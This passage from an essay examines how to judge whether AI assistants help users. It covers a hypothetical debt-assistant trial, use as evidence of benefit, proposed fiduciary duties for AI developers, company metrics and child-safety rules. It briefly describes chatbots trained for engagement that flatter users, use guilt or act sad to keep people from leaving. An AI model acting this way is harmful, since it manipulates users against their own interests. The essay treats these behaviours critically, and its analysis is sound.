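Lonely users used the system more than twice as often as the others and required almost three times as much money to stop. A company with only those two figures would conclude that lonely users benefited most. But loneliness could have raised both figures, so the evaluator should not even count them as two separate findings.

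The trial points the other way. If its errors follow a bell curve, the debt result for users who weren't lonely would be about 2,000 times as probable if Ledger cut their debts by $600 as if it made no difference. For lonely users, the result would be 3.6 times as probable if Ledger made no difference as if it cut their debts by $600. The figure of 2,000 is too high to take literally, because the chance of a flaw in the trial is much greater than one in 2,000. For example, people whose debts were growing might have dropped out of one group more than the other. But even heavily discounted, the result is far stronger evidence than a return rate with a ratio of 1.33.

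The evaluator also found 60 users with screen readers who opened Ledger only about once a week. After the company labelled Ledger's buttons properly, they opened it three times a week, so their low use had been due to trouble using Ledger rather than a lack of interest.

The company can now claim that, among applicants who weren't lonely, those who got Ledger without the prize draw owed about $600 less after six months than those who waited, and were no worse at making a budget on their own. The trial didn't compare Ledger's effect on debt with a human adviser's, so the company can't claim that Ledger works better than an adviser.

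For lonely users, the company has no evidence of a benefit and some evidence of harm. The evaluator can't rule out that their debts also fell by $600. The loneliness result comes from a small group and is one of several comparisons, so the evaluator should try to replicate it before relying on it. For people with screen readers, the company can claim only that they use Ledger more when it works.

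### When use is good evidence

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an assistant to match receipts to bank statements. She did the job by hand for ten years, so she knows what the assistant replaces. She can see within minutes whether the accounts balance. She pays month by month, can take her records elsewhere, and gets no badges or praise. The supplier doesn't use return visits to train the assistant, so the assistant hasn't learned ways to bring her back other than doing the job well.

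If a user is still using an assistant after a year, that is good evidence that it helps her. If it were useless, she would probably have found out in the first week and gone back to her old method. If the probability of a year's use is 0.8 for a helpful assistant and 0.1 for a useless one, a prior probability of 0.5 that the assistant is helpful rises to 0.89.

The bookkeeper's continued use is strongest as evidence of benefits she can see. She knows whether the accounts balance, but she may be wrong about how much time she saves, as the experienced developers in METR's study were. She could also miss two errors that cancel out, because the totals would still look correct. An accountant could find such errors by checking a sample of her books, and timing her work with and without the assistant would show how much time it saves. Her continued use is also not evidence about bookkeepers whose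 employers require the same assistant.

### Should anyone overrule the user?

One of Ledger's lonely users might object to this conclusion, saying that talking to Ledger is the best part of her evening and that a loneliness questionnaire is no reason to take it away.

One reason to defer to her is that she knows things an evaluator doesn't, such as what her evenings were like before, how frightened she was of her debts, and which friendships she was glad to lose. The choice of welfare measures also reflects somebody's view of a good life, and a company or government can impose its own view in the name of wellbeing. Many people would add that adults have a right to make decisions that turn out badly.

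In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept much of this case. They want Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude should voice its concerns and then try to fix the bug as the programmer asked. But they also want Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing, and they concede that deciding how much latitude to give users is difficult.

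The case against deference is that it assumes the choice came from the user. If the company hid the costs, limited the alternatives or trained the product to do whatever brought people back, deferring to the user partly means deferring to the company. The user's knowledge of her own life is still valuable but may not cover what the company has influenced. For example, she knows how she feels after a conversation with Ledger, but not how many friends she would have seen if she had never signed up.

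Measuring users' welfare doesn't require overruling their choices, though the two sides often argue as if it did. An evaluator's findings could lead a company to stop advertising use as proof of benefit, tell users what the trial found, change a default setting, or withdraw a feature. The first three actions leave users free to carry on as before. A company should therefore need much less evidence to change its advertising than to withdraw a feature people want.

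Withdrawing a feature doesn't always overrule users either. A companion app that stops using guilt to keep people from leaving after they have said goodbye respects a choice they have already made. If Ledger's company let lonely users keep it but told them about the trial, they could decide whether the best part of their evening was worth the risk.

### What people can do that hens and cows can't

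Unlike Duncan's hens, which could not tell him why they went back into the trap-nest, people can explain their choices. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment could say that they stayed on TikTok for fear of missing out. But people can't report effects they haven't noticed, as with the Turkish students who were unaware that they had learned less with a chatbot.

People can also disapprove of their own wants, whereas a cow going to the concentrate, as far as anyone can tell, has no opinion about whether she should want it. A man who opens a companion app every night may wish he didn't want to, and his wish is evidence missing from a count of his visits.

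People who distrust their future choices can commit themselves in advance. The participants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* agreed beforehand to let software block their AI assistants. Two weeks after the block ended, those who had gone without AI for two weeks reported feeling more competent and more autonomous than those who had stopped for a day, both by about 0.18 standard deviations. The groups had not differed clearly on either measure when the block ended, so the result could be a delayed effect or chance. It is slight evidence against the idea that restrictions always make people feel less in control, at least when people have agreed to them.

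Finally, people, unlike cows, can dispute how an evaluator has judged their welfare. A Ledger user could point out that the questionnaire treats an evening alone as a problem, though she enjoys spending hers reading novels. The evaluator should show a draft of the findings to users from each group, record their objections and say which ones changed the conclusion.

These abilities make human choices better evidence in some ways, but they also create weaknesses that evidence from hens doesn't have. A chatbot can give its user reasons to keep using it, which a milking robot can't do with a cow. People also know when a researcher is studying them and may give the answers they think the researcher wants.

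### Could companies owe their users a duty of loyalty?

In law, a fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interests, as a trustee or lawyer must. Two proposals from 2026 would extend similar duties to AI. Lange applies four of them to developers whose users come to rely on an assistant over time:

- Loyalty, which forbids a developer from putting its own interests above the user's.
- Care, which requires it to look for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice.
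- Candour, which requires it to disclose important facts and changes.
- Good faith, which limits the reasons for which it may change the assistant.

The duties apply if the developer has undertaken to act for the user. Lange argues that a developer can do this through design, without a contract. An assistant that presents itself as attentive to a person's needs, asks for personal information and stays with her for months invites her to rely on it.

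How the duty of loyalty applies depends on what the company measures. Feedback that tracks benefit, such as falling debts among Ledger's users, creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings track benefit imperfectly, so relying on them raises a question of competence before one of loyalty. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings mislead but doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict because the company gains when a user returns, whether or not she benefits.

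Lange compares such a conflict to a trustee putting a client's money into a business the trustee profits from, which is wrong even if the investment does well. A regulator therefore wouldn't need six months of debt figures to object that the team rewarded for Ledger's weekly return rate also decides how Ledger talks to lonely people.

Lange's remedies include separating those two jobs, recording why the company made each decision, and letting independent reviewers examine how it trains and tests the system. These may not be enough if the company trains an assistant for engagement, because the conflict is then built into the assistant's replies, unlike a financial adviser's commission, which is separate from the advice. The company may have to stop training the assistant that way.

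The duty of good faith also restricts well-meant changes. Suppose a developer decides that people would be better off with an assistant that challenged them more. It expects to lose engagement, announces the change in advance and may be right. Lange still considers it a breach to impose the change on people who had set up the assistant to work differently, because signing up for an assistant does not mean accepting the developer's view of a good life. Lange thinks the developer should offer a setting instead, except where the change is needed to meet legal requirements, prevent abuse or protect children.

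That rule is a useful check on paternalism, but it favours whichever design came first. Lange gives developers wide freedom over an assistant's original design, so a company could launch a new product that challenges everyone but could not change its existing product to do so. People who have grown used to flattery may also be the least willing to authorise its removal.

Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it designs an assistant to seem like a trusted human adviser. The company could still pursue engagement, but it would have to put the user's best interests first. The assistant would also have to disclose conflicts of interest, for instance if a user asked about small-business loans and the company had taken money from payday lenders.

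Erickson answers the worry about autonomy by arguing that a good adviser can inform people without controlling them. Someone who asks about vaping should get the information along with a warning about the risks. How far an adviser should go beyond a warning depends on how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and whether it falls on other people. Erickson also addresses the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer, replying that the duty would fall on the company and that hammers don't present themselves as confidants.

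Both proposals work only if someone can tell what is in the user's interest. Lange asks reviewers to apply "user-interest criteria" without listing them, and Erickson leaves open how cultural differences should affect the answer. Khan and Pozen raised a practical objection to an earlier plan to treat online platforms in general as fiduciaries. They argued that such duties would be hard to enforce at scale and might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the proposal to extended use of hosted assistants and presenting it as a supplement to regulation.

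### What companies say they measure

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said that it cared most about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for. That is a more direct measure of benefit than return visits, but it requires the company to know what each person came for and whether they got it. Someone who leaves with a plan for a difficult talk with her boss won't know whether the plan works until after the talk. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and worked with more than 90 physicians on guides for scoring sensitive conversations.

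Under Lange's scheme, OpenAI would have a conflict of interest if it let its count of return visits shape ChatGPT's behaviour, even if most people returned because ChatGPT was useful. OpenAI has also looked beyond return visits, combining an analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with surveys of users' feelings about the product, according to MIT Media Lab.

At Meta, Li and colleagues use their engagement forecast to choose among saved stages of a model's training and to adjust the assistant's standing instructions. The randomised experiments that follow also measure engagement, so they can confirm the forecast without showing whether a version is good for people.

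Anthropic's stated aim is different. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and accept reliance on it if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, a user who wants working code may not want to learn to write it. They also say that Claude is central to the company's commercial success and may not behave as they intend. The aim is good, but people return to bad habits as well as to trusted friends, so Anthropic can't tell from return visits whether it has succeeded. Anthropic also reports tests of how Claude handles sycophancy and conversations about suicide and self-harm. These tests examine the model's replies and don't measure how its users are doing months later.

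### What regulators require

Most of the new rules on engagement protect children. Since 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The smallest companies are exempt. Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026) notes that the European Commission needed more than 60 pages of guidelines to explain this requirement. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of services that face closer legal scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

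The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which is not yet law, would regulate chatbot design. According to Roeingh (2026) in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, companies would have to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a child had told it in earlier conversations, unless safety required it. Social networks and games could not switch a chatbot on automatically or encourage children to use it.

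Roeingh doubts that anyone can say in advance where attachment ends and dependency begins. A child who confides in a chatbot every day may be fine, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The proposal also doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models, although training can give a chatbot the agreeable manner that makes it feel like a friend.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the state's governor signed a law in October 2026 restricting twelve categories of companion features for users under 18, including flattery and simulated emotions. In a memo, the law's sponsor objects to chatbots that try to prolong use by acting sad when a child leaves. Brinsa adds that everyone gets the child's version until they prove they are adults, so a rule meant for children also limits what adults can choose.

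US Representative Becca Balint has introduced a bill that would ban features such as avatars and the bubbles that make a chatbot appear to be typing, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each affected minor (*US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Minors*, 2026). *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns that nearly 100 state bills could create a confusing patchwork of rules and cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

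A ban on particular features is easier to enforce than a duty to leave children better off, because an inspector can check whether a chatbot shows a typing bubble. But a banned feature may be harmless, and a company can replace it with another that works just as well. To find out which features matter, a company could take teenagers whose parents consent, remove a feature for one group but not the other, and compare how easily each group stops using the chatbot and how often they see friends.

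The European proposal would require companies to assess risks before release and keep monitoring afterwards. It would exempt micro and small companies from the monitoring, even though a test before release could easily miss emotional dependence, which may take months to develop.
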